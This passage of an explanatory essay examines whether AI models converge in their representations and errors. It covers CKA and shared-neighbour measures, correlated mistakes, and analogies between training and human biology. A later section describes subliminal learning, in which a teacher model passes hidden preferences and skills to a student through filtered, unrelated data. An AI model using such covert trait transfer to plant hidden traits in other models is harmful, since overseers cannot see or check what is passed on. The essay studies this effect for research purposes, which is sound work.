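| Apple | 20 | 20 |
| Pear | 21 | 21 |

One measure counts shared nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the *k* closest inputs in each model and calculates the fraction that the two models share, then averages this fraction over all inputs. In both models, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the car's is the lorry, and so on for every input, so the score with *k* = 1 is 1.

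Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how far apart the inputs are. It first subtracts each model's average position from all its positions. Then, for every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, it multiplies their two vectors together number by number and adds up the products. This gives a table of values K(i, j) for one model and L(i, j) for the other, and

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

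where each sum covers all pairs. If the two tables are proportional, CKA is 1. When a model has only one number per input, as here, CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two columns. That correlation is 0.50, so CKA is only 0.25. The models agree about which things are alike, but model A puts vehicles between animals and fruit, while model B puts animals in the middle.

The measures can also differ in the other direction. If animals are very far from vehicles in both models, CKA will be close to 1 even if different animals are closest together in each model. Whether two models have "similar representations" therefore depends on the measure.

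### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated models share some neighbours by chance. With *n* inputs, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among that input's *k* neighbours in the other. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%, whatever the size of the models.

The chance level of CKA does depend on the models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average for randomly paired inputs as

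√(d₁ × d₂) / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of independent directions in which each model's activity varies. With 1,001 inputs and 100 directions in each model, unrelated representations have an average CKA of 0.10. With 500 directions it is 0.50. Larger models usually have wider layers, which leave room for more directions, so they can look more alike without having learned anything in common.

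*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes this problem and a second caused by model depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper models.

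To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeated the calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and set the new zero at the score that about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If *s* is the original score and *c* is this threshold, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if *s* is below *c*. Suppose a small language model has a score of 0.60 with an image model and a threshold of 0.50, while a large one has a score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65. Their corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the smaller model is now the better match.

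Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and corrected CKA did not increase systematically with model size. The correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement, and they named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

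Despite the rising trend, the models don't agree closely. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues with 256 pictures, the typical image model and language model shared only 9% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 4% expected by chance. All the image models in the 204 pairs were transformers, like the language models, so this evidence concerns convergence between kinds of data and can't show that different architectures converge.

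### Disputes about what converges

Shared neighbours are a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing the two therefore can't show which of these differences matters. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into one network with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two models have in common.

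After correction for chance, the number of shared links also rose with model size. The researchers then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if the models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original level. At a setting ten times as strict, they fell to about 6%, and their tendency to rise with model size weakened. On this evidence, models increasingly agree about which things are related, both locally and globally, but agree much less about how closely they are related.

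The global part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the example with six inputs, the shortest network connecting them has five links in each model. The models share three of these, which link cat to dog, car to lorry, and apple to pear, but the measure of shared neighbours already included them. Shi and colleagues proved that the shortest network always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour. In the real models, these links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but the researchers couldn't establish that they increased with model size.

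Another dispute concerns the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement on neighbours between image and language models falls sharply when the test uses many more pictures. Shi and colleagues also found that agreement on ten neighbours fell from 9% to less than 1% as they went from 256 pictures to 16,384. But ten neighbours are the closest 4% of 256 pictures and the closest 0.06% of 16,384, so the larger test requires agreement on much finer distinctions, such as which of many pictures of brown dogs is most like a given one. When the researchers increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of pictures, agreement stayed roughly stable. Image and language models therefore seem to share broad groupings but few fine details.

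Shi and colleagues (October 2026) also question whether CKA stops rising with size. They measured the trend as a rank correlation between a language model's size and its score. For the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the best score over all layers changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The threshold had grown at least as fast as the score, as in the invented example with 0.60 and 0.70. In the Pythia family, where the score grew faster than the threshold, the trend fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead of the best ones, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

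They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, though their results also cast some doubt on the trend in shared neighbours. Researchers usually limit extreme values in a model's activity before making the comparison. For the BLOOMZ family, at a fixed middle layer, skipping this step changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in shared neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92. Each family also has only a few sizes (LLaMA-1 has three), so some of these trends could easily arise by chance. There is good evidence that image and language models share more neighbours than chance predicts, but it is less certain that larger models always share more.

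### Likeness before training

If architecture alone produces similar representations, networks should already be alike before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* found a higher average CKA for untrained language models (0.864) than for trained ones (0.612). Chance could have raised these scores, because the models' activity vectors are long, the study used only 800 problems, and the researchers didn't correct the scores by shuffling. But they also counted shared neighbours. With five neighbours and 800 problems, chance gives less than 1% overlap, yet untrained models shared 59% and trained models 44%, so much of the similarity among untrained models is real.

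A likely reason is that an untrained transformer preserves information about its input. Each layer adds its result to what it received and passes on the sum, so two problems with similar wording still produce similar activity after many untrained layers. Any network built this way will group the problems by their wording to some extent. Training then changes the groups differently in each model.

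This doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that trained models become more alike as they become more capable. Models could become less alike early in training and more alike later, as the predictions of Pythia models with different seeds did. But it does mean that a high similarity score isn't evidence of shared learning unless it is compared with the score for untrained networks of the same designs.

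The study also compared early and late layers. For each model, the researchers found the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The researchers conclude that models read a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. However, late layers also prepare the model's output, and the models divide text into different tokens, so activity in those layers might differ even if the models' reasoning didn't.

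Similarity also depended on the subject. In science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong, though the difference in everyday reasoning was negligible. In school mathematics, they were more alike on easy problems (a CKA of 0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). The researchers suggest that arithmetic has only a few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas a science question can be answered correctly in several ways. They proposed this after seeing the results and haven't tested it. If they are right, models that share an ability also share a representation only when the task can be solved in few ways.

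Separate training runs of one design produce representations that match in much finer detail than those of different kinds of model. Shi and colleagues compared four pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. When the number of test inputs rose tenfold, the models' agreement on each input's ten nearest neighbours stayed at about 98% of its previous level. It fell to about 62% for pairs of image models and to 27% for an image model paired with a language model, while chance would give 10%. But the Pythia models also shared their training text, so the agreement can't be attributed to architecture alone.

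Comparisons between networks and brains raise the same difficulty. Researchers record brain activity while a person or animal looks at pictures, then measure how well a network's activity on the same pictures matches or predicts it. Gröger and colleagues cite findings that the choice of measure can change which network looks most like the brain, and that networks with very many units can predict brain activity well without working like a brain. A good match is evidence that a network has *learned* to see as animals do only if the network matched much less well before training, when its weights were random. If it already matched well then, the likeness comes from the architecture.

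*Convergence Without Understanding* compares language models to mammals. The brain areas that first process images are similar across mammal species and detect edges and their angles, because natural images everywhere contain edges. The systems that use this information to plan and move differ much more. Language models may likewise share their early processing and differ in how they use it, though the analogy is only a suggestion.

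### Agreement on wrong answers

Shared correct answers are a poor test of whether two models are similar, because two accurate models will agree on most questions. Researchers therefore look at questions that both models get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong answer.

If two models both answer a four-option question incorrectly, the chance that they choose the same wrong option is one third, assuming they choose independently and the three wrong options are equally attractive. With ten options, the chance is one ninth.

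But wrong options are seldom equally attractive. Suppose a model that answers wrongly chooses a common misconception 80% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 10% of the time. When two such models are both wrong, they choose the same option with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, even if they are independent. A mistake in the answer key also raises measured agreement, because two models that both choose the correct answer are counted as sharing an error.

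Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer. The HELM leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 four-option exam questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 openly available models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13% by chance.

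The researchers then estimated how much of the agreement was associated with a shared architecture, a shared developer, and accuracy. The table applies their results to pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard that are average in other respects, such as size. Accuracy is measured in standard deviations from the mean of all the models.

| Pair of models | Expected agreement when both are wrong |
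|---|---|
| Nothing in common, average accuracy | 40% |
| Same developer | 46% |
| Same architecture | 47% |
| Same developer and architecture | 54% |
| Nothing in common, both 1 SD above average | 45% |
| Nothing in common, both 2 SDs above average | 54% |

A shared architecture adds about 8 percentage points to how often two models agree. This probably overstates the architecture's own effect, because the leaderboard includes many models that different people made by further training the same base model, so they share much of their training as well as their architecture. Two models with nothing listed in common already agree 27 points more often than chance, so most of the agreement has some other source. Part of that source could still be the broad design the models share, since many of them are transformers, but comparing them with each other can't show this.

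For agreement between models, high accuracy matters as much as a shared developer and architecture together. On HELM, where most of the architectures are secret, it matters much more than a shared developer. Two models that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree about 14 percentage points more often than two average ones, while having the same developer adds only 2 points.

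Better models may agree on more of their errors because they are converging on the same way of thinking, but they also fail on a different set of questions, which could raise agreement by itself. Suppose a test has 400 ordinary questions and 100 with a tempting wrong answer. Two weak models fail all 500. They guess at random among three wrong options on the ordinary questions and choose the tempting answer on the rest, so they agree on (400/3 + 100)/500, or 47%, of their errors. Two strong models get the ordinary questions right but still choose the tempting answers, so they agree on 100% of their errors. Agreement more than doubles, although both pairs handle the tempting questions in the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't rule this out, because it treats all questions and all wrong answers alike.

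Some agreement is too strong for this explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers know of no public link between them. Two unrelated models seem unlikely to agree this often, so one may be a version of the other, or both may come from a common source. Error patterns can reveal a shared origin that developers haven't disclosed, which is one reason it is risky to assume that models from different companies were trained separately.

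Multiple-choice questions are also an artificial task, so Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the full 20%.

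A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that on creative tasks, answers from different language models resembled one another much more than answers from different people did.

### Errors in forecasting

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of a fixed list of wrong answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

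Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise. But the correlations between their errors are much less informative than they seem, because each model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have errors of −0.5 whenever the outcome is "yes" and 0.5 whenever it is "no", so their errors correlate perfectly even though their answers carry no information about the outcomes.

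Even unrelated forecasts can give a high correlation. Suppose that half the outcomes are "yes", which gives them a variance of 0.25, and that two forecasters choose their probabilities at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The variance of each forecast is then 0.0625. The covariance of the errors comes entirely from the outcome, so the correlation is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80

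which is slightly above the average of 0.77 that Spiro found. Real models have some skill, which changes the calculation, but 0.77 can't by itself show that they share mistakes. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for questions that ended in "yes" and questions that ended in "no", where the outcome can't create a correlation.

Spiro also reports that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Comparing these figures with those for models would be fair only if both came from the same kind of question and used the same definition of error.

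The average errors have a similar problem. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. But a model's average error is its average forecast minus the share of questions that ended in "yes", and that share is the same for every model. If it were 40%, forecasters who answered 50% to every question would all overestimate by 10 points. The models may still share a bias toward "yes", learned from similar text or post-training, but these averages don't establish it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

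### From likeness to ability

Two models can have identical abilities but different representations. Suppose one model encodes an input as two numbers, *x* and *y*, and its last layer adds them. Another encodes the same input as 10*x* and *y*, and its last layer multiplies the first number by 0.1 before adding. Their outputs are always equal, but differences in *x* are ten times as large in the second model's encoding, so an input's nearest neighbours may differ between the two models.

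Shi and colleagues found this in practice with simple networks that learn to compress an input and then restore it. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of runs had internal representations with a CKA within 0.01 of perfect agreement, however much data they trained on. When they added a small penalty on large weights, the runs' representations reliably agreed once the networks trained on at least a few thousand examples.

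Similar representations don't guarantee similar abilities either, because a model also has to use the information it encodes. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, a classifier trained on one model's activity could predict whether another model would answer correctly. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 63% expected from always predicting the more common result. But when the researchers removed the part of a model's activity that the classifier relied on, the model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, so most of this shared information had little effect on what the models did.

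Shared errors don't show that models have the same level of ability, since the measure leaves out every question that either model gets right. If one model fails 10 questions out of 100 and another fails the same 10 and 30 more, they may give the same wrong answer to all 10 questions they both miss, yet score 90% and 60%. Shared errors do reduce the benefit of using several models together. If three models are each right 80% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as for one model.

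Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models with the same developer or architecture as the grader.

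## Which parts of the comparison with human biology hold

People who compare AI models with humans rarely say which part of a model corresponds to a gene, a childhood or a whole person, but the comparison's predictions depend on this. If training a model is like bringing up a child, two models with the same architecture are like identical twins raised in different homes. If training is more like evolution, they are like two species built from the same kinds of cell, which could be as different as a spider and a horse.

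### What training corresponds to

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, while an outer algorithm, the training method, keeps editing the inner one so that it plays better. Human biology fits the same pattern, with the brain as the inner algorithm and natural selection as the outer one. On this mapping, pretraining corresponds to evolution.

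Byrnes thinks this is the wrong way to picture the development of a general AI. He expects such a system to be a learning algorithm that can read a book and then understand the subject better. People wrote all the well-known learning algorithms instead of finding them by automated search. In his picture, programmers do the work that evolution did for the brain, and training corresponds to what one person learns in a lifetime.

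Large language models don't fit either mapping exactly. A user can paste a new book into the prompt, and the model will answer questions about it without any change to its weights. Pretraining produced this ability to learn from text, much as evolution produced people's ability to learn. But pretraining also stored facts in the weights, such as the capital of France, that people have to learn during their lives.

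In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) traces some of the confusion to the word "learning". In neural network research, it means extracting regularities from data and storing them in the network's weights. In neuroscience, it means a lasting change in behaviour caused by experience. A spider that can hunt at birth has not learned to hunt in the neuroscientist's sense, but its genes contain information about hunting that natural selection accumulated over many generations.

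Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate in this way, and that even humans, who spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, can tell faces apart soon after birth. One reason is that children get too little instruction to learn as neural networks do. One network learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for nearly four months to collect that many. Language models don't need labels, but they need far more data. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take about 470,000 years to read at one token a second. This suggests that pretraining gives a model some of what people get from evolution, as well as what they learn in childhood.

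The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. A human brain has very roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at a factor of a million or more. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and concludes that genes must encode general rules for wiring a brain.

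An architecture is similarly compact. The code that defines a transformer might take up 20 kilobytes, while 7 billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, or 700,000 times as much. This is a good reason to treat the architecture as a model's genome, but a genome does more than an architecture. A colt can walk within hours of birth, while an untrained transformer can't do anything useful. Zador describes cells in a rat's brain that each become active when the rat is in a particular place. The tendency to form such cells is innate, but the rat has to learn which cell goes with which place. A transformer's architecture provides even less than the innate part, because it contains nothing specific to places.

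*The Genomic Code* (2024) defends comparing evolution to training. It describes the genome as a network in which genes influence one another, with weights that evolution sets. It also notes that each new individual inherits only a compressed model and has to grow a brain from it. A new copy of an AI model, by contrast, gets the finished weights. Researchers have built systems closer to biology, such as one in which a small "genomic" network generates the weights of a larger one, but developers don't make today's leading models this way.

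The choice of mapping also affects forecasts. Some people argue that human abilities quickly outgrew anything evolution had built into the brain, and that AI training will produce a similar jump. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope replies that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. One plausible cause is that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so abilities could accumulate much faster once people could pass them on through language. AI developers can already keep everything a model has learned by saving its weights.

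The table sets out the two mappings.

| In AI | Training as a lifetime | Training as evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Genome | Cells and chemistry that all animals share |
| Base model | Educated adult | Newborn |
| Post-training | Training for a job | Childhood and schooling |
| Two base models with exactly the same architecture | Identical twins raised apart | Two species |
| Two finished models with the same base | One adult trained for two different jobs | Two members of one species |

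GPT and Gemini share a broad design, though probably not an exact configuration. If training is like a person's lifetime, the two models are like two ordinary people, who should have the same basic faculties if their upbringings were similar. If training is like evolution, the similarity among humans is not evidence about GPT and Gemini, and the comparison applies only to models with a common base, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

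### What counts as an individual

The statement that people differ widely is about individuals, so applying it to AI requires deciding what counts as an individual. It could be a model family (such as all versions of Claude), a single set of weights, or one running copy answering one user.

The same AI models can seem to differ a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether we count each set of weights once or count every running copy. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70. If we count each set of weights once, the standard deviation is 8.2 points. If 98% of running copies use the best model and 1% use each of the others, the standard deviation among copies is 2.2 points.

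A set of weights is the closest match to a person for questions about ability, because the weights store most of what the model can do. A running copy may be a better match for questions about a particular task, since only it has the notes and messages from its own conversation. A model family is a poor match, because a developer can give two models the same family name without reusing any weights.

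*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations, and treats each model as a population. A prompt plays the part of a gene, the next token plays the part of an allele (a version of that gene), and each text the model generates is an individual. "I like chocolate" and "I prefer ice cream" are two individuals with the same allele for the first gene, because both start with "I", and different alleles for the second. This makes sense for the paper's purpose, because a model gives varying answers to the same prompt. But the individuals in each population all come from one set of weights, so the variation among them can't show how much models differ in ability.

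### Sex, mutation, experience and copying

Sexual reproduction keeps the human brain's design uniform, but nothing similar restricts AI developers. A company can change any number of parts in its next model without having to keep it compatible with other companies' models. Leading models have similar designs because developers copy what works, and this similarity could disappear quickly. If one company found a much better design and kept it secret, its models could have complex machinery that all other models lacked. The recombination argument rules out such a difference between people.

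Merging is the closest thing to sex among models. A developer combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found merges to be much rarer than other ways of deriving models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Merging is easiest between close relatives, because two models with the same base usually still have matching units in the same places. In two separate training runs of the letter-guessing network, unit 3 might come to respond to "th" in one and unit 7 in the other, so averaging the two resulting networks would mix units that do unrelated things.

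Harmful mutations have no close counterpart either, because copying a model normally introduces no errors. *evolution is dumb and slow right* points out that computers can easily correct copying errors if they store redundant code. If a computer stores each bit three times, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong about three times in a trillion.

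Developers sometimes degrade a model on purpose by quantization, which means rounding its weights to save memory. Yax and colleagues found that a large model stays closer to its original after rounding than a small one does. Training can also go wrong by accident, as it did in the two outlying Pythia runs. Unlike a person, who can't return to an earlier genome, a developer can discard a bad run or go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

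Even twins who grow up together have different friends and hear different conversations, whereas models from different companies may learn from many of the same web pages. When Yax and colleagues arranged models by the similarity of their outputs, OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models came out close together, although different organisations had made them. All three had learned from versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Overlapping data, separately from architecture, can therefore make models more alike than a comparison with people would suggest.

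The largest difference is that developers can copy a trained model exactly. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which can be copied in about two minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A commenter on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* pointed out that new ideas can spread in the same way. Once one instance has learned something, a developer can copy that instance, while each person has to be educated separately and at great expense. This works best when a single instance does the learning. If a thousand copies each learn something different, the developer has to merge them or train one model on what they all found.

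Learned abilities also pass from one AI model to its successors, which biological inheritance almost never allows. A mathematician's children have to start with counting, but Z.ai could build GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and keep the abilities learned in pretraining.

### Family trees of models

Many models people download descend from other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models made by fine-tuning an existing model on examples accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face. Models made by continuing the pretraining of an existing model accounted for 16%, and quantized versions for 4%.

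Laufer and colleagues reconstructed such family trees from records of 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has 18 direct descendants: five are fine-tuned versions and the rest are quantized. The researchers measured how alike two models are by comparing the words in their metadata, which lists facts such as a model's licence, languages and intended task.

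Models in the same family resembled each other more than models chosen at random. But fine-tuned "siblings", which share a parent, were more alike on average than a parent and its child, whereas random mutation should produce the opposite. Licences, for instance, changed in about 15% of parent–child pairs. If such changes were random and independent, two siblings would both keep the parent's licence only 72% of the time (0.85²) and would seldom switch to the same new one, so they should match each other less often than they match their parent.

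Two siblings can differ from their parent in the same ways because developers tend to make the same changes. A typical parent supports many languages and has a long description, while its children often list only English and have descriptions about half as long. User demand may affect the models' abilities similarly, for example if many developers fine-tune one base model for programming. The study didn't test this, because it compared descriptions, not weights or test scores. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that writes the descriptions automatically.

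*PhyloLM* compares what models do. For each prompt, let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that two models give to each possible continuation. The similarity is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where each sum covers all continuations of all prompts. If one model continues a single prompt with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, and another does the reverse, S is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. Identical models score 1. Yax and colleagues found that 128 prompts, with 32 samples for each, gave a good balance of precision and cost.

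The researchers applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. It recovered the known family tree of five Mistral models from their outputs alone. With a different set of prompts, it found the right branches but the wrong root. The researchers then used the similarities between models to predict scores on six standard benchmarks, each time for a model family they had left out of the fitting. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, and the predictions accounted for about half the variance.

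The open model families in the study were all transformers, so relatedness was a better guide to their ability than their shared broad architecture. However, the similarities may partly measure ability directly, because the prompts came from mathematical texts and programming problems, and two weak models may continue those in similarly poor ways even if they are unrelated.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

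A common origin also lets models influence one another in a way that has no human equivalent. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, removed anything that mentioned the preference, and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect largely requires a shared or closely matched starting point.

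A tiny network shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose it computes one hidden value, then multiplies it by 1 to get its score for a certain number and by 3 to get its score for "owl". At the start, the hidden value is 1. Training the teacher to favor "owl" raises the hidden value to 1.2, so its owl score rises from 3 to 3.6 and its number score from 1 to 1.2. Training a student with the same starting weights to copy only the number score also raises its hidden value to 1.2, which raises its owl score to 3.6. Another student has the same architecture, but its starting weights multiply the hidden value by 1 for the number and by −2 for "owl". When it learns to copy the number score, its owl score falls from −2 to −2.4.

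Later experiments also found that the effect is much stronger within one model than across model families, but their results differ on whether it ever transfers between families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

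Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the possible causes by using pairs of small models that shared only some parts of their history. They had to retrain two models because some released models that were meant to have different starting weights did not. The table shows how often a student ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, and the median gain among the students that did.

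| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
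| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. It helped considerably in Pythia, but in OLMo, shared training text helped slightly more. The last column includes gains only for the successful students, so the typical effect between different models is smaller than those figures.

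When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, sharing the teacher's base model gave no consistent advantage. But the full probabilities include those for animal names. When the researchers removed these names from training, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, although some still passed between copies of the same model.

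Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the effect as fragile. They trained the student using an adapter, a small set of added weights, while its original weights stayed fixed. The effect depended on the adapter's size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the student's opening instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect isn't only a product of adapters.

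Like preferences, skills can pass between models in this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, with any about counting or spelling removed. A student model from the same base reached 59.8% after training on those answers. In a similar experiment, training on answers from a model without the extra skill produced no improvement. A human teacher can't improve a pupil's spelling by talking about unrelated subjects, even if they are identical twins.

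### Three thought experiments

Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights but different training text, like some of the OLMo pairs, resemble identical twins who go to very different schools, one specialising in science and the other in crafts. The comparison predicts different skills with traces of a common origin, and the transfer of preferences between such networks is one of those traces. But the twins' genes influence how well they learn any subject, while a network's starting weights are random numbers that contain no knowledge. Starting weights should therefore matter less to a model's ability than genes do to a person's. The results of Yamaguchi and colleagues fit this, since the training text affected their models' average score far more than the seed did.

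In AI, one counterpart to people with different brains but the same schooling is a pair of networks with the same architecture and training text but different starting weights. Such networks usually have similar overall scores but make different individual errors. A stronger version of the comparison also changes the architecture. The transformers and Mamba models that Bae and colleagues trained had similar average scores, though Mamba did much worse on trivia questions. By analogy, people with the same schooling should get similar results except on tasks that a brain's design makes hard.

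Zador describes deer mice that grew up with foster mothers of another species but still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. Their upbringing did not change how they burrowed because the behaviour was innate. Models start with almost no innate behaviour, so identical training should make them more alike than an identical upbringing makes animals.

Finally, when a company runs one model for many users, the running copies are like a thousand exact copies of one trained adult. They have the same level and profile of ability, so if the adult is a surgeon who can't mend a pipe, none of the copies can either. Their answers can still differ, depending on the prompt and on chance.

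Taking a majority vote also improves accuracy less among a thousand copies of a model than among a thousand different people. Suppose the copies answer yes-or-no questions, and each copy is right 90% of the time on 80% of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. One copy scores 74% on average. A majority vote among 1,001 copies scores 80%, because it is nearly always right on the first group and nearly always wrong on the second. If 1,001 people each had an independent 74% chance of being right on every question, their majority would almost never be wrong.

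Copies are much more useful when someone can check the answers. If each copy of an adult has a 1% chance of writing a program that works, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds is above 99.99%. But if the adult has no chance of solving the problem, a thousand copies don't help.

### Large differences within one design

The human comparison is most useful for showing how much ability can vary within one design. Great mathematicians have the same brain regions as other people, so it shouldn't be surprising that one transformer proves theorems and another can barely add. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* gives the example of savants, some of whom can do long calculations of the kind usually left to computers, although their brains have the same highly parallel design as other people's. This usually comes with some loss of general ability.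 Systems that share an architecture can therefore differ in what they are good at, as well as in how capable they are overall.

Small differences can also grow. A commenter on the essay suggested that people's performance depends heavily on how much of human culture's knowledge they can absorb. Suppose two people start with equal knowledge, and what they know helps them learn more. If one person's knowledge grows by 10% a year and the other's by 12%, the second person knows about 1.7 times as much after 30 years. Similarly, the transformer's small advantage over the LSTM in its scaling exponent becomes a large saving in compute when developers train bigger models.

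Small changes to a design or its training can also have large effects. Das and colleagues found this when they varied the size of the starting weights, and Allen-Zhu found it when he added a minor component to a transformer. Genes may control similar settings in the brain.

But the human case can't show how often such differences will occur in AI. Large networks usually tolerate small changes to their settings so well that, according to the essay, researchers can often copy settings from related papers without testing alternatives. Competing developers also look for good settings and imitate each other's successes, while no one adjusts the settings of human brains to match those of the most able people.

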